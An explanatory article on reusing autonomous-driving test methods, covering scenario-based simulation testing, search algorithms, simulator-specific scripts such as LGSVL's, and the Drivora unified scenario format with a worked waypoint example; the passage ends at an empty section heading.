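# Reusing autonomous driving test methods: simulator-specific scenario scripts and unified scenario definitions

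## What are a driving scenario and a test method?

An automated driving system (ADS) is software that drives a vehicle, using data from cameras, radar and other sensors to control the steering, throttle and brakes. Its developers need to find its faults before it carries passengers, but testing on public roads is slow and expensive. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out right in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage on a street. Developers therefore do much of their testing in a simulator, a program that computes a virtual world of roads, vehicles and weather.

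Regulators rely on simulation too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for these systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

Researchers have written many programs that search a simulator for traffic situations in which an ADS fails. Most of these programs work with only one simulator and one ADS, and each describes traffic in its own format, so other groups can rarely reuse them or compare their results. One proposed remedy is a shared scenario format, such as the one in *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026). How much a shared format helps depends on what researchers want to reuse.

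### The simulation loop

The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the ADS controls. Every other simulated vehicle is an NPC vehicle. NPC stands for "non-player character", the video-game term for a character that no player controls.

A simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, according to Zhong and colleagues, the simulator outputs the current state of the world (where everything is and how it moves) and an observation for the ADS, such as the front camera image. The ADS computes driving commands from that observation and sends them back. The simulator then applies the commands to the ego vehicle, moves the NPC vehicles as the test prescribes, and computes the next state of the world.

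CARLA, an open-source simulator used in much of this research, has a server, which runs the world, and a client program, which sends it commands. The sample code in *Foundations*, a page of CARLA's documentation, sets a fixed step, or "tick", of 0.05 seconds, so ten seconds of driving take 200 ticks. The client triggers one tick, collects the camera image, and triggers the next. Testers generally want the server to wait for the client, because by default it runs as fast as it can, and a slow client can lose data or mix up data from different moments.

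The loop is closed, meaning each command changes what the ADS receives next. If the ego vehicle brakes, the car in front looks smaller in the following images than it would have otherwise. A replay of recorded traffic lacks this property, and Zhong and colleagues note that it quickly becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path.

Many driving systems are a chain of modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A simulator can skip the cameras and give the later modules the positions of all objects directly, so the observation doesn't have to be an image. *DriveTester* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2024) does this with Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Its simulator writes object states into the channel where Apollo's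 perception module would normally put its results, then reads Apollo's control commands. This avoids the computation needed to draw a 3D world, but it leaves perception untested, because the data includes even a pedestrian whom the cameras would have missed in the dark.

### From a traffic situation to a concrete scenario

A scene is a snapshot of the road, everything on it, and how those things relate to one another. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. The cut-in is a standard scenario in this field. The ego vehicle drives in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, and a slower NPC vehicle, a little way ahead in the left lane, moves over in front of it.

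That description is enough for engineers to discuss the scenario, but a simulator can't run it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls a description in words a functional scenario and defines two more exact levels. A logical scenario lists the parameters and gives each a range of values. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value from its range.

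Which parameters does a cut-in need? De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, start from a description much like the one in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It comes down to four numbers: the speed of the ego vehicle, the speed of the other car, that car's sideways speed, and the starting headway, meaning the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap between them. Suppose a tester sets these ranges and then picks two concrete scenarios from them:

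| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 25 to 35 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| NPC speed | 20 to 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| NPC sideways speed | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Starting headway | 0.2 to 2 s | 1 s | 0.4 s |

In scenario A, the gap starts at 30 metres and closes at 5 metres per second. The lane change covers 3.5 metres sideways and takes 3.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle doesn't brake, 12.5 metres remain when the lane change ends. In scenario B, the gap starts at 12 metres and closes at the same speed, so without braking the ego vehicle hits the other car after 2.4 seconds, partway through the lane change. Both are instances of the same logical scenario, but scenario A is a much weaker test.

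Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, write the two levels compactly. If ψᵢ stands for a parameter and [aᵢ, bᵢ] for its range, then

LS = {(ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ])} and CS = {(ψᵢ, xᵢ)}, with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ.

Menzel and colleagues also allow a logical scenario to carry probabilities for the values, and conditions that link one parameter to another. The cut-in could use such a condition. As they stand, the ranges permit an ego vehicle at 25 m/s behind an NPC vehicle at 30 m/s, which simply pulls away. (ASAM OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format for exchanging scenarios, added support for logical scenarios in version 1.1, according to ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO User Guide*.)

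The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous, which has caused some confusion. The table fixes how scenario B begins and what the NPC vehicle does, but the outcome also depends on the ADS. One ADS brakes at once and stays clear, while another brakes later and runs into the back of the other car. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes the concrete scenario that a tester specifies before the run from the one recorded afterwards, which includes the actual path of every vehicle. To run the same test on two driving systems, a tester needs the scenario specified beforehand, and this is what "concrete scenario" usually means in testing.

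Menzel and colleagues point out that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only once somebody adds the expected behaviour, meaning what the ADS must do or avoid for the run to pass.

### Testing as a search

Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios. With two more parameters it is a million, and each one takes a simulator run. Most of them will be as dull as scenario A. Search-based testing is a way of spending the runs on the dangerous ones, by treating the choice of scenarios as an optimisation problem. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, define such a problem as a tuple P = (T, D, F, O):

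- T is the system under test, such as an ADS.
- D ⊆ ℝⁿ is the search domain. Each point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in it is one test input. For the cut-in, n is 4 and D is the box that the four ranges span.
- F: D → ℝᵐ is the fitness function, which gives each test input one or more scores.
- O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} is the oracle, which turns the scores into a pass or a fail.

Their example is a lane-keeping system. The test input is the shape of a road, the fitness function is the car's largest distance from the centre line, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold.

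Why have a fitness function at all, if the oracle already sorts the good runs from the bad? Because a pass is uninformative. An oracle for collisions returns the same answer whether the ego vehicle missed the other car by 40 metres or by 40 centimetres, and a search that knew only this could do no better than guess. The fitness function says which near miss to pursue. Yan and colleagues build theirs partly from the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. Their danger score for a scenario is

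ADV = C × P − minTTC,

where C is the number of collisions, P a fixed reward for each collision, and minTTC the smallest time to collision during the run. The score rises as the cars come closer to hitting each other, and a collision adds the reward on top.

The tester also has to choose an oracle. De Gelder and Op den Camp try three: no collision, a time to collision that stays above one second, and a measure of how hard the car would have to brake that stays below a set limit. The law can also supply an oracle. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, require the ADS to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds a threshold when that vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the threshold is 0.71 seconds, or 1.32 seconds if the automated vehicle has standing or unbelted passengers, since it cannot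 brake as hard. Scenario B falls under this rule. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of its lane is 30 centimetres over the line after 1.15 seconds. That leaves 1.25 seconds to a collision at 18 km/h, so an ADS with belted passengers would fail if it crashed.

Zhong and colleagues surveyed 32 works and found little agreement on what the search domain should include. Some methods vary only an NPC vehicle's initial position and speed. Others change its behaviour when the ego vehicle comes within a trigger distance, and a few control it at every time step. Finer control can express more situations, but it also makes the search space much larger.

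The search algorithm first draws a few scenarios at random from D, say four cut-ins, and the simulator runs each with the ADS driving. If the smallest gaps between the two cars in these runs are 38, 27, 16 and 6 metres, the algorithm keeps the cut-ins with gaps of 16 and 6 metres as parents. It makes new scenarios by crossover, such as taking the headway from one parent and the NPC speed from the other, and by mutation, such as raising the sideways speed from 1 to 1.2 m/s. The simulator runs the new scenarios, the fitness function scores them, and the algorithm keeps the best for the next round. When the time budget runs out, the algorithm returns every scenario that the oracle marked as a failure. Sorokin and colleagues also replace some of the weaker scenarios with new random ones in each round, so that the search does not settle too early on one kind of crash.

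A search like this can find scenarios that are too dangerous to be useful tests. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the highest-risk cut-in has the NPC vehicle swerve out of the ego vehicle's blind spot and into its side. No driver could have reacted in time, so a tester learns almost nothing about the ADS from the crash. Their method therefore also uses a model of real traffic data to score how natural a scenario is, and lets the tester set the balance between danger and naturalness.

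### Method, scenario and verdict

People who want reusable tests may want to reuse the method, the scenario or the verdict. The method is the search algorithm that finds dangerous scenarios. The scenario is what the algorithm finds, such as a cut-in with a headway of 0.4 seconds. The verdict is whether the ADS passed or failed that scenario. Being able to reuse one of these does not imply being able to reuse the next.

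A group with a new ADS may want only the test method. Cheng and colleagues moved four existing search methods onto DriveTester without changing their core algorithms, and the methods found new failures in Apollo. This is useful, but it doesn't mean that anyone can load and replay the crashes the same methods had found earlier on other simulators.

Two driving systems need to be compared on the same scenarios, because the choice of scenarios can change which one scores higher. Yan and colleagues tested Apollo against Highway Agent, a simple rule-based driver. Highway Agent scored slightly higher on natural scenarios alone, 86.21 to 84.35, but Apollo won 85.06 to 61.65 on a set that covered several levels of risk. If two groups had each tested one of these systems on their own private scenarios, their scores could have put either system ahead. Sharing the scenarios would fix this, and it doesn't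 require sharing the algorithm that produced them.

The verdict is the hardest part of a test method to transfer, because even restating a scenario can change it. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 real cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways and simulated each at ten different headways, both with the other car moving as recorded and in simplified versions with only a few parameters. They then compared whether the recorded and simplified versions ended in failure. The choice of parameters significantly affected the results, and the size of the effect depended on the driver model and the pass criterion.

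Changing the simulator can also change a test's result, even when the scenario stays the same. The tuple (T, D, F, O) doesn't include the simulator, although every fitness score comes from one, so Sorokin and colleagues have to add their simulators to the algorithm as a separate input. They ran one lane-keeping model on the same 70-metre road with three curves in three simulators. The model stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. They also cite earlier studies of what testers call flaky tests, which gave different results when repeated in the same simulator.

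## How does a scenario script tie a test method to one simulator and one driving system?

A search algorithm outputs only numbers, which for the cut-in are one value for each of the four parameters. A scenario script then has to load a map, place two cars on it, start the ADS, move the NPC vehicle across the lane line and record how close the cars came. The algorithm doesn't depend on a particular simulator or ADS, but the script uses the commands of one simulator and usually works with only one ADS.

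### Inside a scenario script

LG Electronics' Silicon Valley lab built the LGSVL simulator on the Unity game engine and later renamed it SVL Simulator. Its *Dreamview API* contains a short script in which Apollo drives across a map. The version below condenses that script and adds an NPC vehicle and a collision report, using commands from the simulator's *Python API Guide*. Names in capitals stand for longer identifiers.

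```python
sim = lgsvl.Simulator(host, 8181)
sim.load(BORREGAS_AVE)
ego = sim.add_agent(LINCOLN_WITH_APOLLO, EGO, start)
ego.connect_bridge(apollo_host, apollo_port)

dv = dreamview.Connection(sim, ego, apollo_host)
dv.set_hd_map("Borregas Ave")
dv.set_vehicle("Lincoln2017MKZ")
dv.setup_apollo(goal_x, goal_z, modules)

npc = sim.add_agent("Sedan", NPC, left_lane)
npc.follow(cut_in_waypoints)
ego.on_collision(record_crash)
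sim.run(time_limit=20)
```

The commands are the most visible dependence. A CARLA script connects through a "client" object and gets a "world" object from it, as CARLA's introductory guide shows, so the first line above would fail in CARLA. Most simulators have their own commands of this kind, according to *BA-TRACE* (Ito, Iwakami and colleagues, 2026). Replacing them is manageable, because many have counterparts elsewhere and an error message points to each one that needs replacing. The values inside the commands and the simulator's default behavior cause more trouble.

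The script has to select matching maps in LGSVL and Apollo. LGSVL uses a long code to identify its map, a copy of a suburban street block in Sunnyvale, California. Apollo has its own high-definition (HD) map of the same block, a detailed record of lanes, signals and signs. The block has four names: a code beginning "aae03d2a" in the simulator, "BorregasAve" in the simulator's store, "borregas_ave" as a folder in Apollo, and "Borregas Ave" in Dreamview, Apollo's web interface. If the two maps don't match, Apollo plans its route along lanes that the simulated street doesn't have.

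Positions depend on the map and on the simulator's axes. In LGSVL the second coordinate is height and the third points forward, so a waypoint at (10, 0, 30) lies on the ground. In a simulator that puts height third, the same numbers put the car 30 metres above the ground. The axes are easy to swap, but a point in the left lane of LGSVL's Borregas Avenue map may still be inside a building in one of CARLA's towns. LGSVL can export its lane layout to several common map formats (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020, *LGSVL Simulator*), but the export doesn't include the 3D street that appears in the camera images.

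Vehicle names also depend on the simulator. LGSVL offers six types of NPC vehicle, from "Sedan" to "SchoolBus", and stops with an error if a script uses any other name. When moving a script to a new simulator, the tester has to pick a substitute vehicle, which will have a different size. If the new car is half a metre longer and its centre starts in the same place, its rear bumper is 25 centimetres closer to the ego vehicle, which is a large change for a near miss of 40 centimetres.

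Some scripts let the simulator control the traffic. LGSVL can fill a map with vehicles that keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and try to avoid accidents. A number called a seed fixes their random choices so that the same traffic can be repeated. Another simulator models driver behavior differently, so the same seed won't reproduce that traffic there. If a programmer translates the commands in a script that specifies "random traffic, seed 650387", the script may well run on the new simulator, but it will test the driving system in different traffic.

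The script above avoids this by giving the NPC vehicle waypoints, which in SVL Simulator each have a position, a speed and an angle. The vehicle drives from one waypoint to the next and ignores traffic rules and other cars, but the simulator still determines how it moves between waypoints. A waypoint can also have a trigger distance, which makes the NPC vehicle wait until the ego vehicle is within that distance. If the new simulator has no such trigger, the tester has to write one, or the cut-in may happen while the ego vehicle is still far away.

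A script can depend on how its simulator handles time. In LGSVL, simulated time advances only when the script calls `run`. If the script takes half a second to compute the next command, the cars stay where they are in LGSVL but keep moving in CARLA's default mode. The length of a time step can also affect test scores. If one car closes on another at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 25 centimetres per step at 20 steps a second and by 50 centimetres at 10 steps a second. A fitness function based on the smallest recorded gap can therefore give the same motion slightly different scores at the two step lengths.

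Four lines of the script deal only with Apollo. They connect to Dreamview, choose Apollo's map and vehicle settings, start a list of Apollo's modules and send a destination. Apollo and the simulator exchange data through a bridge, a program that converts the simulator's sensor data into the ADS's message format and sends driving commands back. Another ADS has no Dreamview, uses different module names and needs a different bridge.

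The examples in LGSVL Simulator's *How To Run a Scenario or Test Case* work with Apollo 5.0, and the guide tells users to change the ego vehicle if they use a different driving system. For Autoware, another open-source driving system, this might mean replacing the examples' Lincoln with a Lexus. A tester who follows that advice to compare the two systems changes both the vehicle and the driving system.

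Part of the scenario is defined outside the script. The script can set the ego vehicle's initial speed, but Apollo controls the speed from then on. According to LGSVL Simulator's *Python API Use Case Examples*, to test Apollo at another speed, the tester has to edit both the speed limits in the HD map and Apollo's planning settings. A search that varies ego speed, one of the four parameters of the cut-in, therefore has to change both sets of Apollo's files.

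Finally, the fitness function needs data from the run. LGSVL's collision report names the two objects that hit each other and the point of contact. The script can also read each vehicle's position, speed and outline, from which a test method computes gaps and times to collision. Another simulator may provide the same data in a different form, or not at all. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* checked eleven safety requirements in CARLA but only four in MetaDrive. MetaDrive is a lighter simulator without pedestrians, cyclists or stop signs, so a search for drivers who run stop signs would find none there.

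Some of these dependences stop the script immediately, which is annoying but easy to notice, so they are not the main danger.

A wrong vehicle name produces an error before anyone can rely on the result. With a different traffic model or time step, the run still produces a score, so the tester may not notice that the score belongs to a different scenario.

### What happened when LG abandoned LGSVL

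Researchers built on LGSVL because it came with working bridges for Apollo and Autoware, the two most popular open-source driving systems. Rong and colleagues pointed out that CARLA and similar open-source simulators usually took significant extra work to connect to a driving system. AV-Fuzzer, a search method from 2020, used LGSVL with Apollo, and so did BehAVExplor (2023), which looks for scenarios that bring out new kinds of behaviour in the driving system. Although these two methods shared a simulator and a driving system, their scenario configurations differed, as Cheng and colleagues note in the Drivora paper.

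LG suspended development of its SVL Simulator on 1 January 2022. According to the notice on the simulator's GitHub page, LG would no longer publish new releases, fix bugs or review other people's changes. LG told the Autoware Foundation (2022) that it had moved the simulator's engineers to areas "more strategically important" to its business.

LGSVL's last release needs LG's cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised to make a reasonable effort to keep the service running until at least 30 June 2022, and it had no plans to publish the service's code or hand the project to anyone else. The long codes in a scenario script refer to maps and vehicles on that service, so the script fails even in LGSVL without the service or a substitute for it.

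Volunteers wrote a substitute, SORA SVL, which runs on the user's own computer, supplies saved copies of the maps and vehicles, and can start simulations under the control of a Python script. In May 2024 its list of planned features still included uploading sensor configurations. LG's notice was still on GitHub in April 2024, next to the simulator's source code, which anyone may modify and share for non-commercial purposes. LGSVL is therefore still usable with some effort, but LG no longer maintains it.

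Apollo users could not easily move to CARLA because they needed a bridge to connect the two. In December 2024, almost three years after LG's decision, Cheng and colleagues wrote in the DriveTester paper that CARLA still had no stable bridge for Apollo. Some researchers turned to simControl, a simulation tool that comes with Apollo, but it lacks a dynamic model of the vehicle and its motion is sometimes unstable. DriveTester has its own traffic simulator partly because of this gap.

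Other methods were originally built for CARLA and a different ADS. SAMOTA, a 2022 search method that approximates the fitness function to save simulator runs, worked with CARLA and Pylot, a research driving system. Suppose SAMOTA finds 50 crashes in Pylot and AV-Fuzzer finds 40 in Apollo. SAMOTA may be the better search method, but Pylot may also drive worse than Apollo, or CARLA may make crashes more likely. A fair comparison requires moving at least one of the methods, and Cheng and colleagues report that moving SAMOTA to Apollo takes substantial manual work.

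### When the driving system cannot move

A driving system can be as hard to move to another simulator as a test method. Osikowicz and colleagues studied how often repeated runs of the same test give different results in each of two simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. In CARLA they used TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a front camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a speedometer. They could not run it in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation, and they say the same of any driving system originally developed for CARLA. The two simulators have different sensor models, data formats and interfaces.

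They therefore used another driver in MetaDrive, a small three-layer network that comes with the simulator. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they compared repeated runs within each simulator, not the simulators with each other. A study of whether tests of one ADS produce the same results in CARLA and MetaDrive would have to run that ADS in both.

A better bridge could convert an image to the right format, but the image would still come from the new simulator's graphics. A network trained to drive on CARLA's images may drive worse on MetaDrive's, and a tester would then have to work out whether a crash came from a fault in the ADS or just from the change in graphics. DriveTester avoids this problem by passing object positions straight to Apollo's later modules, but a network that drives directly from camera images has no input for object positions.

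Test tools can depend on a driving system in ways that don't involve a simulator's commands. DoppelTest, for example, is a tool that looks for bugs in Apollo. The script in its tutorial *Using Cyber Bridge* begins by importing Apollo's definitions of position and route messages, so it fails at those lines if Apollo's code is missing.

### Would one common simulator be enough?

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues named LGSVL and CARLA as the dominant simulators in research on testing autonomous driving systems. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues described CARLA as the most widely adopted simulator for evaluating driving systems.

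Literature reviews suggest that the wider field remains scattered. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) covered 91 studies and compiled a wide range of simulators, datasets and driving systems from them. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare, high-risk situations and described a fragmented field without a unified framework or standard benchmarks. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, which maps 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) still list LGSVL beside CARLA and BeamNG as an example of a driving simulator.

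Even if everyone used CARLA, scripts would still be hard to share. CARLA's commands change between versions, so OpenCDA's *Quick Start*, the guide to a CARLA-based research platform, asks users to state their CARLA version and lists only 0.9.11 and 0.9.12 as supported. Scenario formats also differ between platforms. OpenCDA describes each scenario with a Python script and a settings file of the same name. Safebench's *How to Create Scenario*, for another testing platform, asks for a route file, a scenario type file and a configuration file, followed by code for the scenario and its actors' behaviour. A cut-in written for one of these platforms won't load in the other. Relying on CARLA would also be risky, since LGSVL was a common simulator too until one company changed its priorities.

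### Why benchmark scripts give a search little to change

Benchmarks already let researchers test many driving systems on the same scenarios. The CARLA Leaderboard is a public benchmark with shared scoring rules. The newer Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres each across twelve CARLA maps. Osikowicz and colleagues explain that each route contains one dangerous event, such as a slippery patch of road or a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. Groups that run Bench2Drive on different driving systems can compare their scores.

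A search method needs numbers it can change, and Cheng and colleagues object that the Leaderboard and Bench2Drive rely on static, handwritten scripts. In one scenario from CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, the ego vehicle follows another car along a given road in Town01, and at some point the car in front slows down and stops. A search would vary the starting gap, when the front car brakes and how hard it brakes. If the script hard-codes these values, the algorithm cannot change them.

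The test method can still choose which of the 220 Bench2Drive routes to run, but the routes form a list of separate scenarios rather than a space of parameter values. Mutation works on the cut-in because changing the headway from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds is a small step that probably leads to a similar result. There is no small step from a slippery road to a pedestrian between parked cars, and crossover between the two has no obvious meaning.

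"Static" is a little too strong as a description of CARLA's tools in general. According to the release notes for ScenarioRunner, the program that runs CARLA's scripted scenarios, CARLA added support for parameters in a scenario's XML file, outside the code. A search could vary those parameters, but only the ones the scenario's author had included, and a scenario written for a benchmark probably includes few. This is a strength in a benchmark, since scores are comparable only if the scenarios stay the same.

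### The case for writing a script anyway

A script written for one simulator has full access to that simulator's features. In LGSVL, a script can make a traffic light wait until the ego vehicle is within 50 metres, then show green for one second, yellow for one and a half and red for two. A shared format that stores only the three durations would lose the trigger, which the test depends on. LGSVL also has a setting for road damage, and users can add custom sensors, such as one that receives messages from other cars. A format for several simulators has to leave such features out or add extensions that only some simulators support.

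Sometimes the simulator is the reason for the test. Rong and colleagues built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and worked with researchers at UC Berkeley to run thousands of scenarios in it. They then ran some of these on the real track, and the comparison indicated that the simulation was effective for identifying relevant track tests. Being able to run the scenarios on a different map in a different simulator would have added little.

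Scripts are also simpler to set up. The example at the start of this section communicates with the simulator directly, so there is no shared format to learn and no translation layer that might contain its own bugs. A script is the sensible choice for a group trying out one idea with one simulator and one ADS, where a shared format would only delay the first result.

Anyone who later wants to use the method with another simulator or driving system has to adapt it, and sometimes its creators have to do this themselves. Cheng, Zhou and Xie published BehAVExplor in 2023, after LG had stopped work on LGSVL. By the end of 2024, they had moved it to DriveTester.

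## What does a unified scenario definition contain?

Moving BehAVExplor to DriveTester took more than replacing LGSVL's commands. DriveTester reads each scenario from a structured text file in JSON format, in which vehicles follow predefined waypoints. A search method may describe changes in quite different terms, such as adding a bicycle in front of the ego vehicle, an example from Cheng and colleagues. An adapter then has to turn that change into settings the simulator supports.

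Drivora, which Cheng, Briand and Zhou published in January 2026, applies the same idea to CARLA and gives the shared format a fixed list of fields. Cheng and colleagues claim that although test methods differ in what they vary, all their scenarios "can ultimately be expressed using low-level actionable parameters", meaning values that the simulator can use directly, such as a waypoint or a start time. For example, they represent an NPC vehicle's lane change as a sequence of waypoints. This works if the test method plans the lane change completely before the run, but not if the lane change depends on what the ego vehicle does.

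### OpenScenario and OpenSCENARIO

The Drivora paper calls its template OpenScenario, an unfortunate choice, because ASAM OpenSCENARIO already existed and the two have little in common.

In the XML version of the ASAM standard, a scenario is a storyboard made up of stories, acts and manoeuvres. ASAM explains that actions start when a condition becomes true. The DSL version is even less like a list of waypoints. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes it as a high-level, declarative language in which an author states constraints that must hold at the beginning or end of a stretch of driving. For a cut-in, the NPC vehicle might have to begin in the left lane and end ahead of the ego vehicle, in the ego vehicle's lane. Many different movements satisfy those constraints, whereas a Drivora file contains just one of them.

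CARLA users are especially likely to confuse Drivora's format with the ASAM standard because the name "scenario_runner" is used with both. CARLA's own scenario program, scenario_runner, supports part of version 1.0 of the ASAM standard, according to its *OpenSCENARIO Support*. Drivora's repository has a folder with the same name, but it runs Drivora's format.

### The fields of the Drivora template

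The template has seven kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it stores |
|---|---|
| `ego_vehicles` | identifier, vehicle model, route, start time, path to the ADS's configuration |
| `npc_vehicles` | identifier, vehicle model, route, start time |
| `npc_walkers` | identifier, pedestrian model, walking path, start time |
| `npc_obstacles` | identifier, obstacle model, fixed location |
| `map_region` | name of the town, limits of the area used |
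| `weather` | CARLA's weather parameters |
| `traffic_lights` | duration of green, yellow and red |

An NPC vehicle's route specifies its actual movement, waypoint by waypoint, while the ego vehicle's route gives a start position and a destination, and the ADS decides how to drive between them. The configuration path determines which ADS is used.

Drivora allows several ego vehicles in one scenario, which makes their start times important. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, where automated vehicles wait for one another indefinitely. It picks a place where two routes cross, takes the difference between the two arrival times, and moves each start time by half of it. If one car reaches the crossing after 12 seconds and the other after 8, the first car starts two seconds earlier and the second two seconds later, so both should arrive after 10. A car that already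 starts at time zero can't start earlier. This step changes only the two start times, but another step in STCLocker changes starting positions and routes.

Pedestrians also have a path and a start time, although the front page of Cheng and colleagues' repository calls them "AI walkers". In CARLA, that term normally refers to pedestrians that the simulator steers to a destination. If Drivora's pedestrians work this way, CARLA partly determines their exact paths.

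The traffic light fields leave more unspecified. The template has no field for a light's initial colour, so the starting colour depends on the executor, the component that turns the file into a simulator run. Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds, yellow for 3 and red for 12. An ego vehicle that arrives 8 seconds into the run meets a green light if the cycle begins with green and a red one if it begins with red. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes each light more fully, giving its first and last colours, the durations of the first colour and the yellow phase, and a short safety period in which the light stays red before turning green.

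The published Drivora fields also lack the ego vehicle's initial speed, the first of the four parameters in the motorway cut-in. An LGSVL script could set it. In Drivora, a tester who wants the ego vehicle to meet the cut-in at 30 m/s has to give it a long enough run-up, and even then the ADS may not drive that fast.

Apart from this, the template is close to a definition from outside Cheng's group. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines a test case as a tuple (q₀, s₀, …, sₙ), where q₀ is the initial state of the ego vehicle and s₀ to sₙ are the successive states of everything else that moves. The test case excludes the ego vehicle's later states because they are the ADS's response to it. A state in that definition does include speed.

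### What a waypoint stores

Neither the Drivora paper nor the front page of its repository specifies what a waypoint stores or which controller makes an NPC vehicle follow it. Earlier work by the same lead author suggests what a waypoint stores. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) uses a position and a velocity. So does *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which looks for crashes caused by one chosen module of the ADS. STCLocker adds a heading, the direction the vehicle points. A Drivora waypoint therefore probably stores at least a position and a speed.

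DriveTester computes each vehicle's motion from commands, which come from Apollo for the ego vehicle and may come from a PID controller for the others. A PID controller is a standard feedback rule that corrects a car's course based on how large the error is, how it has built up over time, and how fast it is changing. A car that follows waypoints this way stays near them but doesn't pass exactly through each one at the planned time. The executor could instead place the car exactly on every point, but the car might then move in ways that no real car could.

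When a scenario is reused, two executors with different controllers can produce slightly different cut-ins from the same list.

### A lane change written as waypoints

Suppose an NPC vehicle starts 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the left lane and drives forward at 10 m/s. Between t = 2 s and t = 5 s it moves 3.5 metres to the right, into the ego vehicle's lane. Its sideways movement follows the curve

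y = D(3s² − 2s³), with D = 3.5 m and s = (t − 2)/3.

Here s is the fraction of the manoeuvre that has elapsed. At s = 0 the car has not moved sideways, and at s = 1 it has moved the full 3.5 metres. The sideways speed is 7s(1 − s) metres per second, which is zero at both ends and reaches 1.75 m/s in the middle, so the car eases into and out of the lane change. A straight diagonal would need a sudden jump in sideways speed at each end.

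Let x be the distance along the road from the ego vehicle's starting point and y the distance to the right of the left lane's centre. (CARLA's y axis also points to the right of a car that faces along x.) The ego vehicle then starts at (0, 3.5), and the NPC vehicle's positions are as follows:

| Time (s) | s | x (m) | y (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | – | 20 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | – | 25 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
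| 1.0 | – | 30 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.5 | – | 35 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2.5 | 1/6 | 45 | 0.26 | 10.05 |
| 3.0 | 1/3 | 50 | 0.91 | 10.12 |
| 3.5 | 1/2 | 55 | 1.75 | 10.15 |
| 4.0 | 2/3 | 60 | 2.59 | 10.12 |
| 4.5 | 5/6 | 65 | 3.24 | 10.05 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 70 | 3.50 | 10.00 |

The speed column combines the forward and sideways motion, which is why it rises slightly above 10 m/s during the lane change.

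In the template, this becomes one `npc_vehicles` entry. The version below assumes that a waypoint stores a position and a speed. The names inside the waypoints are illustrative.

```json
"npc_vehicles": [{
  "id": "npc_1",
  "model": "lincoln.mkz2017",
  "start_time": 0.0,
  "route": [
    {"x": 20,  "y": 0.00, "speed": 10.00},
    {"x": 40,  "y": 0.00, "speed": 10.00},
    {"x": 45,  "y": 0.26, "speed": 10.05},
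    {"x": 50,  "y": 0.91, "speed": 10.12},
    {"x": 55,  "y": 1.75, "speed": 10.15},
    {"x": 60,  "y": 2.59, "speed": 10.12},
    {"x": 65,  "y": 3.24, "speed": 10.05},
    {"x": 70,  "y": 3.50, "speed": 10.00},
    {"x": 170, "y": 3.50, "speed": 10.00}
  ]
}]
```

The entry leaves out the positions at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds because they lie on a straight line. It adds a waypoint at x = 170 so that the car keeps driving after the lane change. Without this waypoint, the car might stop abruptly in front of the ego vehicle, which would be a different test.

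The waypoints contain no times. The car reaches x = 40 after two seconds only because it covers 20 metres at 10 m/s. If a search raised every speed by 20%, the car would follow the same path but start its lane change after 1.7 seconds and finish it after 4.2 seconds.

The timing also depends on the car's initial speed. If the simulator creates the car at rest and it accelerates at 3 m/s², it takes 3.3 seconds to reach 10 m/s. By then it is almost 17 metres behind schedule, so the whole cut-in happens about 1.7 seconds late. The executor can avoid this by starting the car at its first waypoint's speed.

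### Two methods, one entry

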